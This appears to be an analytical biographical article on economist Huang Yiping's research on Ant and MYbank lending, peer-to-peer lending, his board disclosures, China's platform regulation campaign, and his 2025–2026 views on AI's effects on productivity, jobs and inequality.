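It is less clear how much of this is due to data. MYbank can deduct repayments from a merchant's Alipay revenue, and the platform can threaten to downgrade or exclude a merchant who defaults. In *A discussion of Data vs. Collateral*, the economist Wei Jiang (2021) noted that technology companies monitor borrowers and enforce payment differently from banks. A merchant's access to customers may serve as a kind of collateral, and *Data vs. Collateral* does not separate its effect from that of better information.

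Platform credit may still be vulnerable to recessions. MYbank's lending depends less on property and more on recent sales, especially for merchants on Alibaba's shopping sites, so a slump in spending could cut it quickly. The sample includes only firms with transactions every month, which leaves out many that failed. It also ends two years before China's long housing slump began in 2021. Gambacorta and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Finance* in 2023 with the same main findings, still based on data from 2017–2019.

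Huang's later work revised one implication of the 2020 paper, which had concluded that monetary policy could not affect big tech credit through the value of collateral. In *Big tech credit and monetary policy transmission*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that when policy eased, the online lender took on new borrowers more readily than banks did, so monetary policy still reached small firms by a different route.

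### Predicting who will default

Lending without collateral works only if the lender can judge risk. *Fintech Credit Risk Assessment for SMEs* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an IMF working paper also dated September 2020, compares two ways of predicting default, using 1.8 million loans from a leading Chinese online bank. The conventional method feeds financial data into a scorecard, which gives points for each characteristic and adds them up. The fintech method feeds platform data into machine-learning models, which can detect combinations of characteristics that a scorecard misses.

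The fintech approach predicted defaults better, both in normal times and during large shocks. Both the data and the models contributed to the improvement. Platform data could also substitute for a credit history, which matters for a shopkeeper who has never had a bank loan. The benefits were greater for smaller firms and in smaller cities.

The result fits an earlier BIS paper by Gambacorta, Huang and colleagues (2019), *How do machine learning and non-traditional data affect credit scoring?*, which used data from a Chinese fintech company for May to September 2017. In that paper, however, the advantage declined for borrowers with longer credit histories. Together, the two papers are good evidence that platforms can assess people whom banks know little about, but weaker evidence that they would outperform banks in assessing the banks' established customers. Both papers also test the models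 on loans the lender had approved, so accuracy could be different among rejected applicants.

### The failure of peer-to-peer lending

Peer-to-peer platforms also lent online to people whom banks neglected. Unlike Ant, a typical platform had no record of a borrower's daily sales and no control over the account into which the borrower's customers paid. Individual savers supplied the money and bore the losses when loans went bad.

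Huang wrote two articles on the sector's regulation in 2016 with Wang Jingyi and Shen Yan, one in Chinese and one in English. Regulators at the time defined a platform as an "information intermediary", which could introduce savers to borrowers but could not pool their money or guarantee repayment. Savers therefore had to judge the credit of strangers, many of whom had no credit record. Many platforms had attracted customers by promising safe returns, and some were frauds.

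The institute's 2015 index report shows how hard the danger was to see in growth figures. The index measured customers and transactions, so it rose when a platform expanded, even one that was bound to fail. Online investment grew fastest of the four businesses with separate figures, from 100 in January 2014 to 366 in September 2015. The report did link a slowdown in 2015 to peer-to-peer operators running off with savers' money.

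Huang, Xiang Li and Chu Wang later used loan applications from one platform to study how monetary policy affects risk. In a 2019 paper, they found that when policy eased, risky borrowers became more likely to get loans, as investors looked for higher returns.

Regulators tightened the sector's rules, and savers withdrew after a wave of failures in 2018. In November 2020 an official of the banking regulator announced that no platforms were still operating, down from about 5,000 at the peak. Earlier that year the head of the regulator had said that savers were still owed more than 800 billion yuan.

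### *The Digital Financial Revolution in China*

Huang brought these strands together in *The Digital Financial Revolution in China* (2022), which he edited with David Dollar, an economist at the Brookings Institution. The book grew out of a 2020–2021 joint project by Brookings, the institute and the NSD. Its thesis is that digital finance transformed access to financial services in China, especially for households and small firms that banks had neglected, but that innovation outpaced regulation. Regulators therefore had to control the risks without losing the gains in inclusion.

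This work extends Huang's earlier argument about financial repression. Controls on banks had left a large unmet demand for loans, which technology companies met while regulators tolerated their lending. The evidence is strongest on access to credit. The two 2020 studies measure how much firms borrowed and whether they repaid, not whether the loans left them better off.

### Company posts

Huang worked with Alibaba's financial businesses before and after the institute opened, although public biographies give few exact dates. ANU's profile, written soon after he joined the central bank's committee in June 2015, describes him as an economic adviser to Alibaba Finance. That business had become part of Ant by October 2014, so he probably took the role before then, but it is unclear when he left it.

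The same profile says he had been an independent director of MYbank and the insurer China Life, among others, "since 2013". That date must be wrong for MYbank, which opened on 25 June 2015. An institute biography from his first central bank term lists the MYbank post as a past one, so he had left the board by June 2018. He probably left because the committee's 1997 rules bar its outside economists from holding posts at profit-making institutions, though ANU's profile describes him as serving on the committee and the bank's board at the same time for a period.

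He joined Ant's board in August 2020, as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. AAStocks reported on 25 August that he was one of five new directors, three of them from outside Alibaba. A later institute biography lists him as an independent director of both Ant and China Life. His CV as dean, from January 2024, lists China Life as a former position and does not mention Ant. He had most likely left Ant by March 2024, when he rejoined the central bank's committee. He had also been a director of Minmetals Trust, a state-controlled trust company, and of the Serica investment fund.

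### Disclosure and independence

*Data vs collateral* discloses much of its connection with Ant. Two of its five authors, Li Zhenhua and Chen Shu, disclose that they worked there. The researchers ran their analysis at Ant's headquarters, and the data never left the building. The paper states that the company protected confidentiality but did not influence the content. Huang and Han Qiu acknowledge the national social science grant, which also supported the index, according to *北京大学数字普惠金融指数（2011-2020 年）* by 郭, 王 and colleagues (2021). Three of the six team members on the index's 2024 edition were Ant employees.

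The disclosure about Huang himself is less satisfactory. The September 2020 paper declares that the authors have no "relevant or material financial interests" related to the research. It appeared within weeks of the report that he had joined Ant's board, but mentions neither that post nor his earlier one at MYbank, whose loans it studies. Gambacorta and colleagues repeated the declaration for Huang in slides from September 2021. He may have held no shares, and independent directors are supposed to be independent of management. But they are normally paid and have duties to the company, so readers should have been told about his posts.

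One defence of the research is that only Ant could match millions of merchants' sales with their loans, so the subject could not have been studied without it. Other universities also worked with Ant. Tsinghua University's 2024 index of financial services for new urban residents was a joint project with Ant's research institute and was calculated inside Ant's computing system. Work on the Argentine company Mercado Libre, which *Data vs collateral* cites, also found that platform data predicted losses better than credit bureau ratings did, though it too used data from the lender.

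None of this shows that Ant altered a result, and some of the findings, such as the fall in depth in 2022, are unfavorable to the company. The greater risk is that a company can limit which questions researchers ask, and that the answers are hard to check because an outside economist cannot rerun the regressions without Ant's permission. The results on house prices and default are credible as careful studies of one lender, but they need confirmation from researchers whose access does not depend on the company and who have not sat on its board.

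## Views on platform regulation and artificial intelligence

While Huang was studying how technology companies lend, the Chinese government began a campaign to bring those companies under control. He agreed that they needed regulating but objected to how the government did it. Since 2025 he has also spoken often about artificial intelligence (AI). His main worry is the familiar one that an economy can produce more than its households can afford to buy.

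### The platform campaign

On 3 November 2020 the Shanghai stock exchange suspended the share sale of Ant Group, whose board Huang had joined that August. Trading was due to start two days later, and the sale would have raised about $34 billion, a world record. Regulators had just published draft rules requiring online lenders to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. Ant itself held only about 2% of the loans it arranged.

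At their annual economic conference in December 2020, China's leaders promised action against monopoly and the "disorderly expansion of capital". The market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021 for forcing merchants to sell only through its sites, and handled 175 monopoly cases that year, over 50% more than in 2020. In July 2021 the internet regulator began investigating the ride-hailing company Didi, two days after it listed its shares in New York.

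The campaign wound down in stages. Liu and Wu recount in *如何把握平台经济"常态化监管"的重点?* that on 29 April 2022 the Politburo called for completing the "rectification" of platform companies and moving to normal supervision. A revised Anti-Monopoly Law took effect on 1 August, according to Chen and Fu (2022) in *Antitrust Regulation Insight*. That December, the economic conference promised to support platform companies.

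### What Huang wanted to regulate

In June 2021 the NSD formed a task force of more than 20 scholars to study platform companies. Its main book, *Platform Economy: Innovation, Governance and Prosperity*, came out in 2022. Huang and Huang Zhuo edited a second book, *Essential Elements of Platform Economy*, according to Peking University's *Grasp the Essential Elements of Platform Economy* (2023).

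In his *Lecture to NPC Standing Committee* (2023), given to senior members of China's legislature, Huang described several abuses by platform companies. He said that they had often collected and used personal data illegally and had made merchants sign exclusive contracts. Some had bought start-ups only to shelve their products. Delivery riders worked under harsh algorithms, often without full social insurance. He also said that a platform has a conflict of interest because it sets the rules of a market in which it competes.

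Huang was less worried about the size of platforms, since a platform becomes more useful as more people join it and a successful one will usually be large. In Pekingnology's *Presentation of PKU's half-year research on China's "platform economy"*, a translation of his talk of 18 November 2021, he preferred a test from the American economist William Baumol called contestability. A market is contestable if a rival can enter it cheaply and leave without losing its investment. Even a company with most of such a market has to keep its prices and service attractive.

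On this basis, the task force concluded that monopoly might not be a prominent problem in China. For example, the online retailer Pinduoduo, founded in 2015, grew into a serious rival to Alibaba within a few years. But Tencent was a major investor in Pinduoduo, the delivery company Meituan and the retailer JD.com. Peking University's *12-Lecture Series on Platform Economy Begins* (2021) reports Huang's warning that one super-platform had invested in many of the competitors.

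Some of the evidence also overstated the benefits of platforms. Huang told the legislators that the digital economy had contributed 74.4% of China's GDP growth from 2012 to 2018. His earlier talk shows that the figure covers electronics makers and every industry that uses information technology intensively, so it is weak evidence of what platforms contributed.

The book recommended making supervision routine, coordinating policy, and ending both regulatory campaigns and competition between regulators. Peking University's *Platform Economy* (2022) adds that Huang considered two questions unresolved: how to decide when a platform is a monopoly, and how to trade and price data.

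Huang described the damage in a commentary reported by Peking University's *Boosting, not Bashing, the Platform Economy* (2022), saying that the leading platforms had lost much of their market value, some founders had retired, and investment had shrunk. He wanted officials to drop the term "powerful oversight" and to separate antitrust cases from everyday regulation. The distinction is useful because a contract that shuts out rivals is a matter for antitrust law, whereas a leak of personal data needs a remedy even if the company has no market power.

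Official policy then moved in Huang's direction, but it is doubtful that he influenced the change. The university reported the commentary five days after the Politburo called for an end to the campaign. He had criticised campaign-style supervision the previous November, but by spring 2022 falling share prices and a slowing economy had given the leadership its own reasons to change course.

### The case for the campaign

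The strongest reply to Huang's view of monopoly came from Xie and Wu (2021), two economists at Renmin University. In *平台竞争、三重垄断与金融融合*, they argued that a platform company can hold power at three levels: in a single market, across a group of businesses in different industries, and over the smaller platforms that depend on it. In their account, steady profits from finance pay for acquisitions and expansion, which strengthen the financial business, and financial risk becomes larger, more concentrated and harder to see. They therefore wanted limits on expansion into new industries and on large platforms buying small ones.

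This exposes a weakness in testing contestability one market at a time. A newcomer may be able to enter food delivery cheaply, but if its most likely backers already dominate payments or social media, its arrival does little to disperse power. Ant's lending also supports their point about risk. Ant earned fees on loans whose losses would fall mostly on banks, which gave regulators a good reason to act before the company went public.

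Other arguments concern platforms' conduct. Chen and Fu list forced exclusivity, favouring their own products, and algorithmic discrimination. An article on platform labour in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* (2025) puts the number of platform workers at 84 million in 2023 and describes worsening conflicts over their treatment. It argues that low transaction costs for customers can hide costs that society bears elsewhere.

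Defenders of the campaign can even cite Huang, who told the legislators that exclusive contracts had been common in earlier years and that the campaign had corrected some prominent problems. In *Agility Over Stability*, the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang doubted that the corrections would last, because companies kept lobbying and might capture their regulators. She also thought that the sudden swings in policy had themselves created risk.

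On balance, Huang was right about the method, but the task force understated the need for action, especially in finance. His seat on Ant's board is a further reason to take the opposing case seriously.

### A shrinking digital lead

In May 2024 Huang argued in Caixin that China's international lead in the digital economy was shrinking and that the strongest country was pulling further ahead. He listed the regulatory campaign and tension with the United States among the causes. He must have meant a lead over most of the world, because his own figures for 2021 put America's digital economy at $15.3 trillion and China's at $7.1 trillion.

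In the figures Huang used, the United States had 228 unicorns (start-ups worth more than $1 billion) in June 2020 and China had 122. By September 2022, the United States had about 649 and China about 173, or 54.1% and 14.4% of the 1,199 worldwide. China had gone from having more than half as many as the United States to about a quarter. But its own number had risen, and much of the gap came from an American investment boom in 2021. China probably has fewer new companies because of the campaign, but it is hard to tell how many fewer from these counts.

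Huang had told the legislators that Chinese platforms owed part of their advantage to weak protection of personal rights and separation from foreign markets, and he expected neither to last. Better privacy laws, which he supported, would have reduced that advantage even without a regulatory campaign.

### AI and the Solow paradox

Huang thinks AI could help China catch up. In a *South China Morning Post* interview, republished by Peking University as *Economist Huang Yiping on why China's AI push must be 'job-oriented'* (2025), he said the United States was still ahead in original invention but China was good at putting technology to use. The countries that gained most from past industrial revolutions were not always the ones that made the inventions.

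However, the gains hardly show in national statistics. Huang compares this to the Solow paradox, named after the American economist Robert Solow, who remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity figures. Preliminary work by Huang's team found no clear effect of AI on China's total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. The team did find gains in some sectors, especially among makers of AI tools and products.

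On 9 September 2026, at a technology conference in Shanghai, Huang gave three reasons why computers had taken so long to show up in economic statistics, according to TMTPost's *黄益平：AI经济影响暂不明显属索洛悖论，范式或生变* (2026). He said that statistics measure some improvements badly, the effects take time, and the structure of the economy has to adjust. A bank that gives its staff AI tools, for example, may gain little until it reorganises their work.

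Huang has been inconsistent about how confident he is in AI's effect on growth. In July 2026 he called the delay in gains from AI short-term and said AI would become the main driver of growth, according to the *Securities Times* report *AI改变经济运行底层逻辑 专家表示实施"投资于人"的战略* (2026). By September he said that the final effect was unsettled and that the huge investment in AI might bring lasting gains or prove a bubble. The September position is sounder because a delayed gain looks the same as no gain in the early years, and the eventual success of computers cannot show whether AI's gains are delayed or absent.

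Profits in China's electronics industry rose 96.9% in the first half of 2026, which an official statistician attributed mainly to the spread of AI and demand for computing power. Selling equipment for AI is therefore profitable, but investment in AI will last only if the buyers also become more productive.

In a July 2025 Caixin column, Huang also asked whether AI was changing the basic rules of financial markets, how it was doing so, and what effects it would have if the rules stayed the same.

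### The replacement spiral

The *Securities Times* interview of June 2026, in which Huang discussed inflation and stimulus, also contains his most alarming argument about AI. He called it the "replacement spiral" (替代螺旋), and it works as follows in the interview:

1. A firm replaces workers with AI. This is a rational decision, since it lowers costs and raises output and profit.
2. As other firms do the same, the economy needs fewer workers, so household income falls.
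3. Households spend less.
4. Firms now compete for fewer sales. To protect their market share they cut costs again, by replacing more workers.

The cycle can continue because no firm bears the full cost of its decision. A company that replaces a worker earning 100,000 yuan a year saves the whole wage but loses only the small part that the worker spent on its products, while other firms lose the rest.

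Similar fears were already circulating. *The Paradox of Productivity Reconstruction in the AI Era* (Yao and Liu, 2026) discusses a February 2026 essay by Citrini Research that imagined rapid progress in AI setting off a chain of economic and social crises.

The third step is the weak point in the spiral. When a firm stops paying a wage, the money becomes profit or lets the firm charge lower prices. If the owners spend or invest the profit, or customers spend what they save on other things, total demand need not fall. Huang's argument therefore holds only if those who gain save much more of the money than the workers did and firms do not invest enough to make up for it. This is plausible in China, where households already save heavily, but not inevitable.

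Peng Wensheng (2026), a former head of the investment bank CICC's research institute, describes more hopeful possibilities for employment in *彭文生：AI不是泡沫，就业也无大忧*. In his example, one worker can tend two machines, so a firm that goes from two machines to four has to hire a second worker. Higher productivity can also lower costs and raise incomes, so people buy more and firms hire more, even though each product takes less labour.

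Peng also shows that a bubble and mass unemployment are to some extent alternatives. If AI replaces few workers and does little else for efficiency, the investment may be a bubble, but most people keep their jobs. If it replaces many, the investment has probably paid off. Both could still happen if the spiral went far enough, because machines would earn no return by producing goods nobody can afford.

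Huang said that past industrial revolutions had destroyed some occupations but, after a difficult transition, created far more jobs than they eliminated. He had recently asked Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, how confident he was that this would happen again. Furman replied that six months earlier he might have been confident, but that he no longer was. His change of mind is not new evidence about jobs.

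Two weeks later, in Dalian, Huang said he did not know whether AI would create many new opportunities but was not pessimistic, according to Sina Finance's *AI全面替代劳动后 能否创造很多新机会？* (2026). *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？*, a review of the evidence by his colleagues Li and Wang (2026), supports this caution. It concludes that the effect of AI on inequality depends on whether firms adopt it, which tasks it replaces or improves, and how firms reorganise.

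Huang does not think personal services are safe from AI. When the *Securities Times* interviewer talked about opening a noodle restaurant if AI took over journalism, Huang asked how anyone could be sure that AI had not opened one already. He also mentioned a theory that reverses a standard result about exchange rates. In the past, rising factory productivity pushed up wages across the economy, which made services more expensive and raised a country's real exchange rate. If AI improves services faster than manufacturing, the relative price of services may fall, which may weaken the real exchange rates of countries that depend on services and make their exports more competitive. Huang stressed that this was still conjecture.

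### The Engels pause

At a CF40 event on 27 July 2026, Huang discussed who would receive the gains from AI. He started with the "Engels pause", a period of the British industrial revolution when output grew but workers' pay barely did. According to Cheng (2026), *黄益平：AI重塑收入分配，建议平稳化解职业迭代冲击*, Huang dated the industrial revolution to 1770–1910 and said that real wages stagnated for a long time and that labour's share of income recovered only after 1870, with the help of trade unions and social insurance.

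These dates are too late. The economic historian Robert Allen, who named the pause after Friedrich Engels in a 2009 paper, found that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Wages therefore began to grow faster than output per worker around the middle of the nineteenth century. Allen's data run from roughly 1770 to 1910.

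The difference matters for policy. British unions gained secure legal status only in 1871, and Parliament did not introduce state pensions until 1908, so neither can have started the recovery. Allen argued that new technology increased demand for capital, which raised profits at the expense of wages until owners had reinvested enough of those profits for wages to grow with productivity. Unions and social insurance may still have helped later. But if Allen is right, the outcome with AI depends heavily on whether more investment again makes workers more valuable, as with Peng's four machines, or replaces them.

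Huang expected AI to widen inequality through four channels:

- **Capital.** AI requires heavy investment, so the owners of capital and technology may take most of the gains even when workers become more productive.
- **Tasks.** People who can work well with AI gain, while those doing standard, repetitive work lose income or their jobs.
- **Skills and platforms.** Differences in digital skills widen the gaps between workers, industries and regions, and platforms' economies of scale let a few winners take most of the rewards.
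- **Wealth.** Returns on capital and technology add to each other, so existing fortunes grow faster.

He also thought recent graduates would find it harder to get work, because employers would prefer practical experience. In June he had described almost the opposite possibility, "skill equalisation", in which AI gives a worker with two years' experience the knowledge of a fitter with twenty. Both could be true, because AI may make beginners more capable while also doing the simple work that firms used to hire them for. It is not yet clear which effect will be larger.

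Together, the channels could make strong supply and weak demand permanent. Huang said in September that economists might then have to rethink their assumption of scarcity, and that policy would have to link income, jobs and productivity in a new cycle, according to Jiemian's *黄益平：AI或致"供强需弱"长期化，经济增长范式面临根本转变* (2026). He admitted he had no ready answer. The prediction is hard to reconcile with his productivity findings, because AI cannot greatly strengthen supply until it raises output.

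### Huang's remedies and Cai Fang's

Huang's first remedy is "employment-first" AI innovation, meaning technology that helps workers do more instead of replacing them. He repeated the call in his September 2026 column, *黄益平：AI对经济意味着什么*. He acknowledged in December 2025 that the idea was not originally his. Cai (2025) had already argued in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* that law and policy should steer AI developers towards creating jobs. In the spiral Huang describes, each firm has good reason to replace its workers whatever the others do, so an appeal to firms will not be enough. He has been less clear about which taxes, subsidies or rules would achieve the goal than about the goal itself.

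Huang also proposes better unemployment insurance, help for displaced workers to change occupations, and training that combines a specialist field with AI tools. He wants regulators to curb monopoly among platforms, which is a higher priority for him now than in 2021. He also wants the state to redistribute some of the gains from technology and some of the platforms' excess profits. He suggests that in the long run China could explore a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

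Huang considers a basic income important but insufficient, because people need to be needed. Furman had suggested that people without jobs might form pottery clubs. Huang thought the clubs would do as a pastime, but that people also had to be able to contribute. The crisis he discussed was a loss of purpose, though the *Securities Times* wrote of a possible existential crisis for humanity. Neither his December 2025 interview nor the press reports of his July and September 2026 talks contain any statement on humans losing control of AI or on catastrophic risk.

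Cai Fang, a labour economist and former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, made more specific proposals in an article of 19 June 2026 in the Party School's newspaper, *Study Times*. *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* (Guo and Jia, 2026) translates and summarises the article. Cai wants minimum wages to develop into living wages and every older person to receive a non-contributory basic pension. He would also strengthen the minimum living allowance, borrowing from the idea of a basic income. He proposes training throughout working life and wants labour institutions to gain the technical ability to inspect algorithms. In an earlier article, *人工智能时代的社会保障* (2025), he suggested financing broader welfare partly from the productivity gains that AI would later bring.

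The two economists agree on much of this but differ on the underlying problem. Cai sees mainly a skills mismatch, as AI keeps devaluing old skills and workers have to learn new ones. In Huang's spiral, the problem is a shortage of total demand, which training alone cannot cure because a retrained worker still needs an employer with customers. If Huang is right, Cai's pensions and living wages matter more than his training programmes, because they would give more money to people likely to spend it. They also offer a more direct way to stop the spiral than asking firms to choose a different kind of AI.
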